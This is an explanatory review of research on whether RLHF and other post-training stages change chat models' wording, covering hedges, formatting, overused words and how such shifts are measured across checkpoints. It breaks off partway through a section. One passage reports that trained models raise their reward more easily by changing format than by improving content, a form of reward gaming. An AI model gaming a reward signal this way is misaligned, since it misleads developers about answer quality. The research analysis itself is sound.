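# Whether RLHF changes the surface language of models, and how such shifts are measured

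## How chat models are trained and what counts as surface language

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT start as these models, and their developers then train them further to answer questions instead of continuing the text. Part of this further training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many researchers think this kind of training changes how models phrase things, such as how often they write "perhaps", how warmly they address the reader, and how they use "I". Others attribute the same habits to earlier training. Both sides support their claims by counting words in the output of models at different points in their training.

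A base model has learned from a large mass of text but has had no training as an assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then ask about Italy, since lists of questions are common in such text. An instruct model, the released assistant version, answers that the capital of France is Paris. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this example and also prints two real outputs that both name the right president but have little else in common. Llama 3.1 405B Base, given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with Jeb Bush, a deadline in a gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on that same base model, named Bush in a full sentence, added the dates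 of his two terms and stopped.

### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in web pages, books and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this in unusual detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute. The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion in a "midtraining" phase weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents in a shorter phase. The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so modern base models have often already been trained on assistant-like text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly cautions that the pretraining text of the Llama and Mistral base models may contain the output of other language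 models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner baseline.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) puts this stage at roughly 0.6 billion tokens for OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the same institute, against 4 trillion in pretraining. The SFT dataset is much smaller, but people choose everything that goes into it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 used about 2.15 million, and its developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. The new model can therefore pick up GPT-4.1's favoured phrasing before any training on comparisons between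 answers.

Then comes preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In RLHF, a second network called a reward model learns to predict these judgements. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Lambert gives the goal in a form that simplifies to maximising

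E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π₀ the copy from which this stage began. KL measures how far the two copies differ in the probabilities they give to text, and β sets the price of that difference. With a large β the model stays close to its starting point, and so, one would expect, does its phrasing. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same goal but adjusts the model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

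The "human" in "reinforcement learning from human feedback" can be misleading, because people don't always judge the answers. InstructGPT's reward model learned from human comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. For many of the roughly 260,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues treated a large Qwen model's answer as better and a very small Qwen model's answer as worse, without anyone judging either. For other pairs, a GPT model judged the answers. In the Qwen pairs, any phrasing more common in the large model's answers counts as preferred, whether or not readers would like it.

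The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named in *Tülu 3*. The model earns a reward only if a check confirms its answer, for instance that it solved a mathematics problem or followed an exact instruction, and nobody judges which of two answers reads better. But Olmo 3's version of this stage also includes general chat, which another language model scores.

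Not all developers follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published training stages of several model families. In Apertus 1.5 8B, reinforcement learning comes before DPO, and a further alignment stage comes last. One branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

### Which comparison isolates preference training

In everyday use, "RLHF" often means all training after pretraining. Lambert says this is because OpenAI credited RLHF with ChatGPT's success, and in early 2023 most of the interest in later training was in that one method. The same usage appears in research. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a study of dashes and formatting, labels the base version of Llama 3.1 8B "pre-RLHF" and the instruct version "post-RLHF", though the two also differ by instruction tuning.

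Comparing a base model with its instruct version shows the combined effect of all the later training. Isolating the effect of preference training requires staged checkpoints, which are copies of one model that its developer saved and published after each stage. The relevant comparison is usually between the SFT checkpoint and the one after RLHF or DPO, because the two share all training up to the end of SFT. They also accept the same prompt in the same format, which a base model and an instruct model normally do not. For Apertus 1.5, the DPO checkpoint should instead be compared with the reinforcement-learning checkpoint because of the order of its stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which examines whether models reply in the user's dialect, reports the comparisons separately to distinguish the effects of each stage: SFT against base, DPO against SFT, RLVR against DPO, and instruct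 against base.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. The study drew 16 answers to each prompt from the copies of Olmo 3 7B and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. Changes in wording can be tallied between copies in the same way. The figures are changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. "Instruct" is the ordinary chat version, and "Think" is the version that reasons at length before answering.

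| Copies compared | Training between them | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and SFT | Example answers | −38 | −62 |
| SFT and DPO | Preference pairs | −23 | −4 |
| DPO and final | Reinforcement learning | −5 | +4 |
| Base and final | All of the above | −66 | −62 |

Someone who had only the bottom row would attribute the Instruct model's 66-point loss to "RLHF", but preference training accounts for 23 points of it, and for 4 points in the Think model. Both models went through DPO, so even the right comparison shows the effect of one method with one set of preference pairs on one starting copy. The developers began the Instruct model's SFT from the Think model's SFT copy, so the top row of the Instruct column covers two rounds of training on example answers.

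Few models let researchers measure the effect of each training stage separately. *BODHI* (2026) notes that popular vendors do not release intermediate copies of their models, and its researchers trained most of their own. Closed commercial models lack even a public base version. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that without one, nobody can distinguish the effect of later training from the effect of the model's other characteristics. Evidence about separate stages comes mainly from the Tülu and OLMo families and a few others, most of them far smaller than the assistants people use daily.

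### Three kinds of wording

Surface language here means the choice of words in which an answer puts its content. Three kinds have drawn most of the argument.

Hedges weaken the writer's commitment to a claim. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), following the linguist Ken Hyland, gives "may", "suggests" and "roughly" as examples. Boosters, such as "clearly", "certainly" and "definitely", strengthen that commitment.

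Relational wording addresses the reader as a person. Examples are praise ("great question"), empathy, reassurance, offers of more help and a "we" that includes the reader. Lambert gives two example replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to "stop overthinking it", and the other opens with "That sounds really stressful". Both then recommend some practice and rest.

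First-person phrasing is wording that refers to the model itself, from "I think" to a statement of what the model is. For example, a sample reply that Lambert prints in Tülu's format includes "I'm just a computer program, so I don't have feelings". The kinds of surface language overlap, since "I think" is also a hedge and "I'm happy to help" is also relational.

The two replies about the presentation show how wording can change while the advice stays much the same. Hedges are harder to separate from content, because "this may help" is a weaker claim than "this helps". A fall in hedging could therefore reflect a change in style or in confidence, and only checking how often the answers are right can distinguish the two.

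Formatting is a separate category that covers headings, bullet points, bold type and emojis, usually produced through Markdown, a simple notation for laying out text. Lambert contrasts a one-sentence answer about sleeping better with one that has headings, numbered steps and a closing rule in bold. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier tried to identify which of four model families had produced a text, where guessing would score 25%. Using Markdown features alone, it identified the correct family 77.7% of the time for instruct models but only 38.5% for base models. Using the full text, it scored 96.3% and 87.3%. Base models evidently have recognisable habits that have little to do with layout. It is less certain that these are habits of phrasing, since the full text also contains topics and facts.

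### Counting markers

A marker is a word or phrase that a researcher counts as a sign of a style, and the marker rate is the number of markers per 1,000 words. Dividing by length matters because preference training can make answers longer, and a longer answer may contain more hedges merely because it has more words. Ettinger and colleagues found that the preferred answers in their pairs tended to be longer and that models pick up this bias, so they limited the length difference to 100 tokens in part of the data.

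Suppose someone asks why a basil plant is wilting and gets this (invented) answer:

> That sounds frustrating, but it is easy to fix. I think you are probably watering too often, which may rot the roots. Let the soil dry for a week, and the plant will definitely recover by the end of May.

The answer has 40 words. Two of them, "probably" and "may", are hedges, so the hedge rate is 2 ÷ 40 × 1,000 = 50 per 1,000 words. The one booster, "definitely", gives a rate of 25, as does the one expression of empathy, in the first sentence. If the word list includes "I think", the hedge rate rises to 75. If the program also ignores capital letters, it counts the month "May" as a hedge, and the rate rises to 100.

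Real texts contain far fewer markers than this, so rates from short samples are unreliable. *The Last Fingerprint* reports 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none for the instruct version. Those rates come from four dashes in 8,186 words and zero in 9,241. If both versions used dashes at the same underlying rate, all four would fall in the base sample about one time in twenty. All four could also have come from a single essay.

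Word counts also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each next token is. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) used this setting to study overused words in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. At higher temperatures, the model sometimes picks less likely tokens, so repeated answers differ. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6.

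The chat template is the fixed formatting that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Instruct models train on text in this format, while base models normally receive plain text, so comparing the two usually means changing the input as well as the model. When Šekrst gave small trained models their tasks without the template, the models largely went back to describing themselves the way the base model did.

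### Where the views divide

Some researchers attribute the shift in wording to preference training. Juzek and colleagues consider it a notable cause of the overuse of words like "delve" in scientific English, and Lambert holds that models learn style mainly at this stage and the question-and-answer format during SFT. Supporters of this view add that training can amplify a slight bias in the preference judgements into a large change in the output.

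A rival view is that models mostly acquire the style before RLHF, from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or from the pretraining text. Šekrst's work suggests this is true of one kind of wording, since SFT made first-person AI language the default in OLMo 2.

On the remaining view, the effect of later training depends on the procedure. *The Last Fingerprint* argues that different procedures can strengthen or suppress the same tendency of a base model, and the gap between 23 points and 4 points in Karouzos and colleagues' results fits this view well.

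The disagreement is about a few questions that counting can in principle answer. Between which two checkpoints does the rate of a marker change, and does it change the same way with another developer's data? Does the difference remain when both checkpoints get the same prompt, template and temperature? Does "may" still express uncertainty in the later checkpoint's answers, or does the word list now match something other than hedges?

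## The view that preference training causes the shift

Researchers who attribute the shift in wording to preference training argue that raters slightly prefer certain phrasings, perhaps without noticing, and that training amplifies this preference. This would explain how ratings of whole answers, rather than individual words, could produce habits as conspicuous as the frequent use of "delve".

### How training can enlarge a slight preference

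The RLHF objective weighs the reward r against a penalty, set by β, for moving away from the starting copy π₀, also called the reference model. For a single prompt, it can be written as a sum over all possible answers y:

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give to an answer. The sum is largest when π equals

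π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the second formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the first, which becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

In the optimal model, each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. DPO has the same optimum. An answer that the reference model would never write still has zero probability, so the favoured wording must already occur in that model's answers, if only rarely.

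To apply this to wording, one needs to know how much reward a phrasing earns. Many reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked people to choose between scientific abstracts with many and with few of the words that chat models overuse. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both abstracts had equal rewards. That corresponds to a reward gap of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096.

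Suppose that 10% of the reference model's answers contain the favoured wording, and that these answers otherwise receive the same reward as the rest. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(0.096/0.1), or about 2.6. The odds of the wording rise from 1:9 to 2.6:9, so its share rises to about 22%. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 6.8 and the share is 43%. With β = 1, the share would rise only to 11%. Most of the growth in this example therefore comes from the low penalty, and the raters' preference for the wording can be very small.

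These shares describe the optimum, which training may not reach, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and the model learns from only a sample of possible answers. The calculation also assumes that the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly. If the reward model missed their preference for a wording, training would leave that wording's share unchanged, and if it exaggerated the preference, the share would rise above the calculated value.

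### Format bias in reward models

Reward models can amplify preferences in their training data. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied this mainly with formatting, which an experimenter can add or remove without changing the words.

In existing preference data, preferred answers contain more formatting than rejected ones. In pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models, 38.8% of the preferred answers contained a list, against 31.7% of the others. The gap was larger for bold type in GPT-4's judgements on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, where 42.8% of the answers it preferred contained bold type, against 16.8% of those it rejected. These figures don't prove that formatting influenced the judgements, since better models may simply use more of it.

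The researchers took answers that contained a given pattern and removed only that pattern, which gave them 200 pairs for each one. An unbiased judge would choose the original about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs, and five of the six open preference models tested preferred it in at least 77.5%. The judges disagreed about an affirmative tone, the pattern closest to phrasing. GPT-4 Turbo favoured it in 88.8% of pairs, but the open models ranged from 21% to 85%. If that holds for other phrasings, a developer's choice of reward model could determine whether training makes a phrasing more or less common.

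Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to bias a reward model toward formatting. They removed every answer with bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small share of pairs in which the formatted version was always labeled as preferred. They trained a new reward model on each mixture. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the formatted version.

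| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold, in the models given bold pairs | Preference for lists, in the models given list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100. But the added pairs all favoured the same side, so they show that a few consistent judgements can bias a reward model. When the lean is only 52.4%, the judgements nearly cancel out, and a reward model needs far more of them to detect it.

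The bias then carried over into language models. Zhang and colleagues took a copy of Llama 3 8B that had gone through SFT and trained it with a reward model biased towards both bold type and lists. Both became more common in its answers. The increase was larger when the model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, as it does in PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and in repeated rounds of DPO. Repeated DPO had produced about as much bias after 20,000 pairs as a single round did with 60,000. The researchers' explanation is that a model can raise its reward more easily by changing the format than by improving the content. Stock phrases would seem to be an equally easy way to raise it.

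This experiment is the cleanest evidence for the view. It compares an SFT model with the same model after preference training, so SFT cannot explain the difference. But the experiment concerns layout, and the researchers introduced the bias themselves.

It also gives an idea of how far a real training run is from the optimum. The PPO run began with β at 0.01, and at that value the formula would raise the 10% in the worked example to 99.9%. The reward model favoured bold type in 83% of test pairs, but fewer than a third of the trained model's answers contained any.

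### Whether raters prefer the overused words

The argument about word choice began with "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human writers did. They found 21 such "focal words". One of them, "delves", rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

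Juzek and Ward then showed 201 participants in India pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with focal words and one without. Across the 607 relevant ratings, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.174). They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence (p = 0.023) and had no clear preference in the remaining pairs. After exclusions, the study had too few ratings to detect a subtle effect. The researchers also suspected that instructing ChatGPT to use particular words had made some of the abstracts worse.

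Their 2025 experiment addressed both problems. They first had the base and instruct models of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 PubMed abstracts, and listed the words that the instruct model used significantly more often. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. Of the 814 words on the list, 813 were also significantly more common in the instruct model's text than in the human originals.

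Each word's score was its percentage increase divided by 1,000. The instruct model wrote up to 500 versions of an abstract from one set of keywords, and the researchers discarded every version that contained a notorious word such as "delve". They then paired the highest-scoring remaining version with the lowest-scoring one. In the 30 pairs used in the experiment, the high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, with almost equal lengths. Because the same model wrote both texts from the same keywords, without being told to use or avoid particular words, differences in quality should have been smaller than in 2024.

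This time the 400 participants came from Global South countries where English is widely used, because companies often recruit raters there. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of them, most for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the high-scoring abstracts in 52.4% of these ratings, the figure used in the worked example (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

That test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. A second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tested whether the average differed from zero instead of from one half, which is the relevant comparison. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. At β = 0.1, a preference at the low end of that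 interval would reduce the wording in the worked example from 10% of answers to 8%, while one at the high end would raise it to 50%. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that raters prefer these words, and the size of the preference remains very uncertain.

The word "nuanced" is a further difficulty for this view. No word rose more steeply between the base model and the instruct model, yet participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. If raters' preferences caused the rise, one would expect raters to like the word.

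Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" stood out to participants and put them off, much as "delve" had done in 2024. Raters who worked before such words became notorious would have had less reason to avoid them. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers noticed the split only after collecting their data, and they say they need more data to test it. The scoring is also a problem, because a single "nuanced" adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, more than the average total of the high-scoring abstracts, and that 8.3 depends on a base rate of one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words.

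It is also unclear why raters would favour such vocabulary. Raters in a hurry may skim an unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality. Age may also matter, since raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chat models existed. The researchers found less support for dialect as an explanation. In 2024 they searched a corpus of national varieties of English and found none in which the focal words were especially frequent.

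### The Triangulated Preference Shift

The Triangulated Preference Shift, a metric from 2026, is meant to measure how much of a model's overuse of certain words appears only after pretraining, which raters' choices cannot show. It does not require anyone to choose the words by hand. Juzek and colleagues introduced it with a simpler metric, the Lexical Alignment Score, and *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), a companion paper, develops it further.

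The data are 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The first half of each abstract is the prompt, and the second half is the human text for comparison. The base and instruct models of six families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, generate their own second halves of 120 to 200 tokens, using greedy decoding and without repeating any sequence of four tokens. The base model receives only the half-abstract, while the instruct model is also instructed to reply with only the continuation.

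Next, another language model cleans all the texts, including the human ones, by deleting openings such as "Certainly, here is", repeated passages, and commentary that uses "I" or addresses the reader as "you". This keeps chat remarks out of a comparison of scientific prose. It also makes the metric miss most relational and first-person wording, so its results apply only to the vocabulary of the abstracts.

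The program then reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "delves" counts as "delve", and labels its part of speech. It takes a window of 50 consecutive words from the same relative position in the human, base and instruct texts, and records whether a given word occurs in each window. Longer texts therefore don't give a word more chances to appear, and a word repeated within a window counts only once. The word's prevalence is the share of windows that contain it, adjusted slightly so that it is never exactly 0 or 1. Ming and colleagues take four windows from each text and average them.

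A word's Lexical Alignment Score is its prevalence in the model's text minus its prevalence in the human text. If the word occurs in 18% of model windows and 10% of human windows, the score is 0.08. The Triangulated Preference Shift brings in the base model as well. With H, B and I for the prevalence in human, base and instruct text, it is

min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

Juzek and colleagues give the example of a word with a prevalence of 10% in human text, 12% in the base model's output and 20% in the instruct model's. The instruct model exceeds the human text by 0.10 and the base model by 0.08. The score is the smaller of these differences, 0.08, minus the 0.02 by which the base model already exceeded the human text, which gives 0.06. If the base model had been at 18%, the score would have been 0.02 − 0.08, or −0.06, because most of the overuse was there before the later training.

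The metric may understate the effect it was built to find, because it subtracts the base model's lean from a difference that already excludes it. In the example, the word's prevalence rose by 0.08 between the base model and the instruct model, but the score is only 0.06. If the prevalence were 10% in human text, 15% in the base model and 20% in the instruct model, the score would be zero even though later training had doubled the overuse. The metric would then miss the amplification of an existing tendency, which is what the reward formula predicts.

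Averaged over the six families, high-scoring content words include "furthermore" (0.075), "additionally" (0.065), "highlight" (0.057) and "crucial" (0.052). Ming and colleagues found that 22 of the 30 highest-scoring content words had appeared in earlier studies of AI vocabulary. But the list begins with "to", "these" and "this". Because the score is a difference between shares, words that were already common tend to score higher. A rare word that goes from 0.01% to 1% of windows becomes a hundred times as prevalent but scores only about 0.01. The metric therefore measures a different kind of overuse from the one described in the literature on "delve". Among the hedging words in the lists, "could" rises, while base models already overuse "suggest" and "may".

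Both metrics score a whole text by taking the root mean square of its word scores, so overuse and underuse don't cancel out. Ming and colleagues then divide the instruct text's shift score by the base text's. The table shows these ratios alongside the overall Lexical Alignment Scores that Juzek and colleagues obtained on a further 8,400 abstracts. A lower alignment score means that word usage is closer to human usage, and the human text scored 0.0304.

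| Family | Alignment score, base | Alignment score, instruct | Shift ratio, instruct to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3 | 0.0346 | 0.0306 | 1.73 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.0345 | 0.0317 | 1.42 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.0332 | 0.0326 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.0331 | 0.0338 | 1.19 |
| Mistral | 0.0333 | 0.0320 | above 1 |
| Yi-1.5 | 0.0329 | 0.0304 | above 1 |

Ming and colleagues stress that the ratio exceeds 1 in every family, but this is nearly inevitable, because a word can earn a positive score only if it appears in more of the instruct model's windows than the base model's. The spread from 1.19 to 1.73 is more informative, because every family went through some form of later training and the resulting shift in vocabulary still differed a good deal between developers.

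The alignment scores are evidence against a simple version of this view. In five of the six families, the instruct model was closer to human usage than the base model. When Juzek and colleagues counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, this advantage reversed in four families and shrank in the other two. The improvement must therefore come mainly from grammatical words and punctuation, while the content words that readers notice tended to move away from human usage.

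Falcon-3 has the largest shift ratio, yet it also moved furthest towards the human score. Llama-3.1 has the smallest of the four published ratios and is the only family that moved away from the human score. Later training can correct many of a base model's habits while adding new ones. Supporters of this view can claim that preference training makes models overuse particular words, but not that it makes their vocabulary less human overall.

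Ming and colleagues also sorted content words by origin into Germanic and Romance, the latter being words from French or Latin such as "enhance". In most families, the instruct model used a larger share of Romance words than the base model. The researchers tentatively call this a move towards a "language of prestige", since words of French origin have long marked formal English. Llama's overall share fell instead. Its nouns and adverbs became more Romance, but it used fewer of both. A shift towards formal vocabulary would fit the idea that hurried raters take certain words as a sign of quality, but it would fit equally well with SFT on formally written example answers.

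### Grammar across genres

All of this evidence on words comes from biomedical abstracts, which both people and models write formally. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues studied grammar as well as vocabulary across six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts.

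Their method resembles the one used with the abstracts. They took 12,000 human texts and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared its output with the second passage. They tested the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. After dropping refusals and very short outputs, they had 8,290 texts with a usable continuation from every model. They counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed for comparing kinds of writing.

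The instruct models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. GPT-4o, for instance, wrote of a wrestler who, "leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". The instruct models also used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. GPT-4o used passives with no stated agent about half as often as people. Llama's base models were closer to the human rate on each of these features. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models deviated from human writing in much the same ways.

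A simple statistical classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, gave similar results. It could tell a base model's text from human text about 75% of the time, while its accuracy for the instruct models and GPT-4o was typically between 93% and 98%. A more flexible classifier did about as well on the base models as on the rest, so base models' text also has recognisable patterns, but they show mainly in combinations of features.

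Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs. The Llama instruct models overused some of the same words, including "palpable" and "camaraderie", but at lower rates. The words the base models overused most were largely names. "Deborah" ranked first for Llama 3 8B because one output repeated it 308 times. Reinhart and colleagues infer that the instruct models' word choices come from later training and not just from the pretraining text.

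*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports a compatible result from a benchmark in English and Czech that also uses Biber's approach. Base models generally reproduced the style of a genre better than instruct models. Each model also had its own pattern of deviations, so there was no single "AI language".

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) object that tests of this kind mainly measure what a model learned in pretraining, because a long human passage already contains the patterns of its genre and the model only has to continue them. They instead gave seven instruct models a description of the situation, such as a forum where people post short stories, without the original text. The outputs deviated from human writing in all five kinds of text they tried.

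This supports the earlier finding that instruct models depart from human style, and shows that they do so even in tasks other than continuing a passage. Only continuation tasks support the finding that base models stay closer to human style. Nieth and colleagues left base models out because such models tend not to follow instructions.

### Which stage of later training

The studies of words and grammar compare a base model with an instruct model, which has been through SFT as well as preference training, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. Zhang and colleagues' experiment avoids this limitation. Ming and colleagues concede that the Triangulated Preference Shift does not "disentangle instruction tuning from preference optimization" and cannot by itself establish a cause. They use "preference learning stage" for all the procedures after pretraining that bring a model into line with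 what people expect. Despite the metric's name, the 0.06 in the example with 10%, 12% and 20% is therefore a shift from later training as a whole.

Reinhart and colleagues likewise use the term "instruction tuning" to include people's ratings of answers. They write that nobody can determine the cause more precisely because the developers do not document the process publicly. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that few studies have examined what either instruction tuning or RLHF does to the variety of a model's grammar.

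In 2025, Juzek and Ward explicitly attributed the shift to preference training. They acknowledged that Llama's base and instruct models also differ by instruction tuning, safety measures and training to use tools, but argued that none of these is known to cause overuse of words. That is a reasonable working assumption but weak evidence, because so few people have looked for such effects. In the Olmo 3 results on diversity of meaning, which do separate the training stages, SFT accounted for a larger change than DPO in both the Instruct and the Think model.

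Juzek and colleagues propose two ways to close the gap. The first is to search OLMo's instruction and preference datasets, which the Allen Institute has published, for the words the metric identifies. If "furthermore" is no more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones but is frequent in the SFT examples, preference training is probably not its source. The second is to train models with measured amounts of a lexical bias and see whether it reappears in their output, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold type and lists.

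## The view that the style is mostly there before preference training

The view that assistant style comes before preference training has two versions. One traces the style to the pretraining text and holds that even a base model writes like an assistant when asked to explain something. If so, a base model and its instruct version should differ little in style. The other version traces the style to SFT, in which case the two models should differ a lot, and most of the difference should be there before RLHF or DPO begins.

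### Context shift

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) sets out the pretraining version in the most detail. In pretraining, a model learns the style of each kind of text, such as recipes or forum arguments. People ask assistants mainly for explanations, so the answers resemble the explanatory part of the training text rather than its average. Mahapatra calls this mismatch "context shift".

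The effect can be large. Suppose explanatory articles make up 2% of the training text and have 5 headers per 1,000 words, while everything else has 0.05. A model that imitated explanatory articles perfectly would write 5 headers per 1,000 words, 34 times the overall average of about 0.15. It would seem to overuse headers heavily compared with the whole training text, even though it used them exactly as human explainers do. By the same reasoning, features of storytelling should become rarer, and Mahapatra counts semicolons among them.

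The second part of the account is that headers and lists, once begun, tend to continue. A second numbered item is very likely after a first, whereas a semicolon hardly affects what comes later. If each line of prose had a 5% chance of being followed by a list line, and each list line had a 10% chance of being followed by prose, then in the long run a third of all lines, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), would be in lists. If list lines also had a 5% chance of being followed by a list line, the share would be only 5%.

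On this account, nobody has to reward the style for it to appear. A model that has learned its training text correctly will produce the style as soon as people ask for explanations. This would also explain why assistants from different companies share so many habits. Mahapatra concludes that developers can't fix the "AI voice" by changing the later training, because that training doesn't cause it.

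But human lists also continue once begun, and a model with the right probabilities would only reproduce that pattern, so the second mechanism can't by itself make a model use more lists than human explainers do. Mahapatra also acknowledges that he has not verified either mechanism causally.

Context shift cannot explain Reinhart and colleagues' grammar results either, because the models and the human writers were continuing the same passages in the same genre. The Triangulated Preference Shift also uses matched human text. Context shift is a good objection to studies that compare chat answers with average web text, including Mahapatra's own.

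### A null result from four pairs of models

Mahapatra counted 24 features by matching exact strings and patterns, including punctuation marks, phrases such as "delve into", headers, lists, and small groups of hedging, apologetic and formal words. Each model wrote 1,000 texts at temperature 0.7 in response to 15 prompts for expository writing on subjects such as remote work or renewable energy. He then divided each feature's rate in the output by its rate in a sample of 100,000 pretraining documents. The sample came from Dolma, the models' own training text, for the OLMo models, and from the Pile, an older public collection, for the others.

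Across 13 models, headers appeared on average at 169 times the baseline rate and "in conclusion" at 50 times, while semicolons fell to about 3% of the baseline. To test whether later training caused these shifts, Mahapatra averaged each model's ratios across all features and compared four base models with instruct models.

| Pair | Base, mean ratio to baseline | Instruct, mean ratio to baseline | Instruct ÷ base | p-value |
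|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 12.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 2.4 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but Mahapatra's inference that instruction tuning and RLHF neither create nor amplify the style doesn't follow. With a p-value of 0.26, the data are compatible with no effect and may be equally compatible with a large one.

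The geometric mean of the four ratios in the fourth column, which is the right average for multiplicative changes, is about 2.9, so the best single estimate is that later training nearly tripled the mean amplification. The 95% interval, from a t-test on the logarithms, runs from roughly 0.5 to 17, so later training could also have halved the mean amplification or multiplied it by 17. Four pairs are too few to show that an effect is absent.

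The averages also depend heavily on single features. In the OLMo instruct model, headers occur at 2,097 times the baseline rate, which contributes 87 of the 104.6 average in the table. The mean of the other 23 features is about 18. The header ratio is so high largely because the baseline is the Dolma sample, where headers are about 800 times rarer than in the Pile sample. Against the Pile sample, the same output would have a header ratio of about 2.6.

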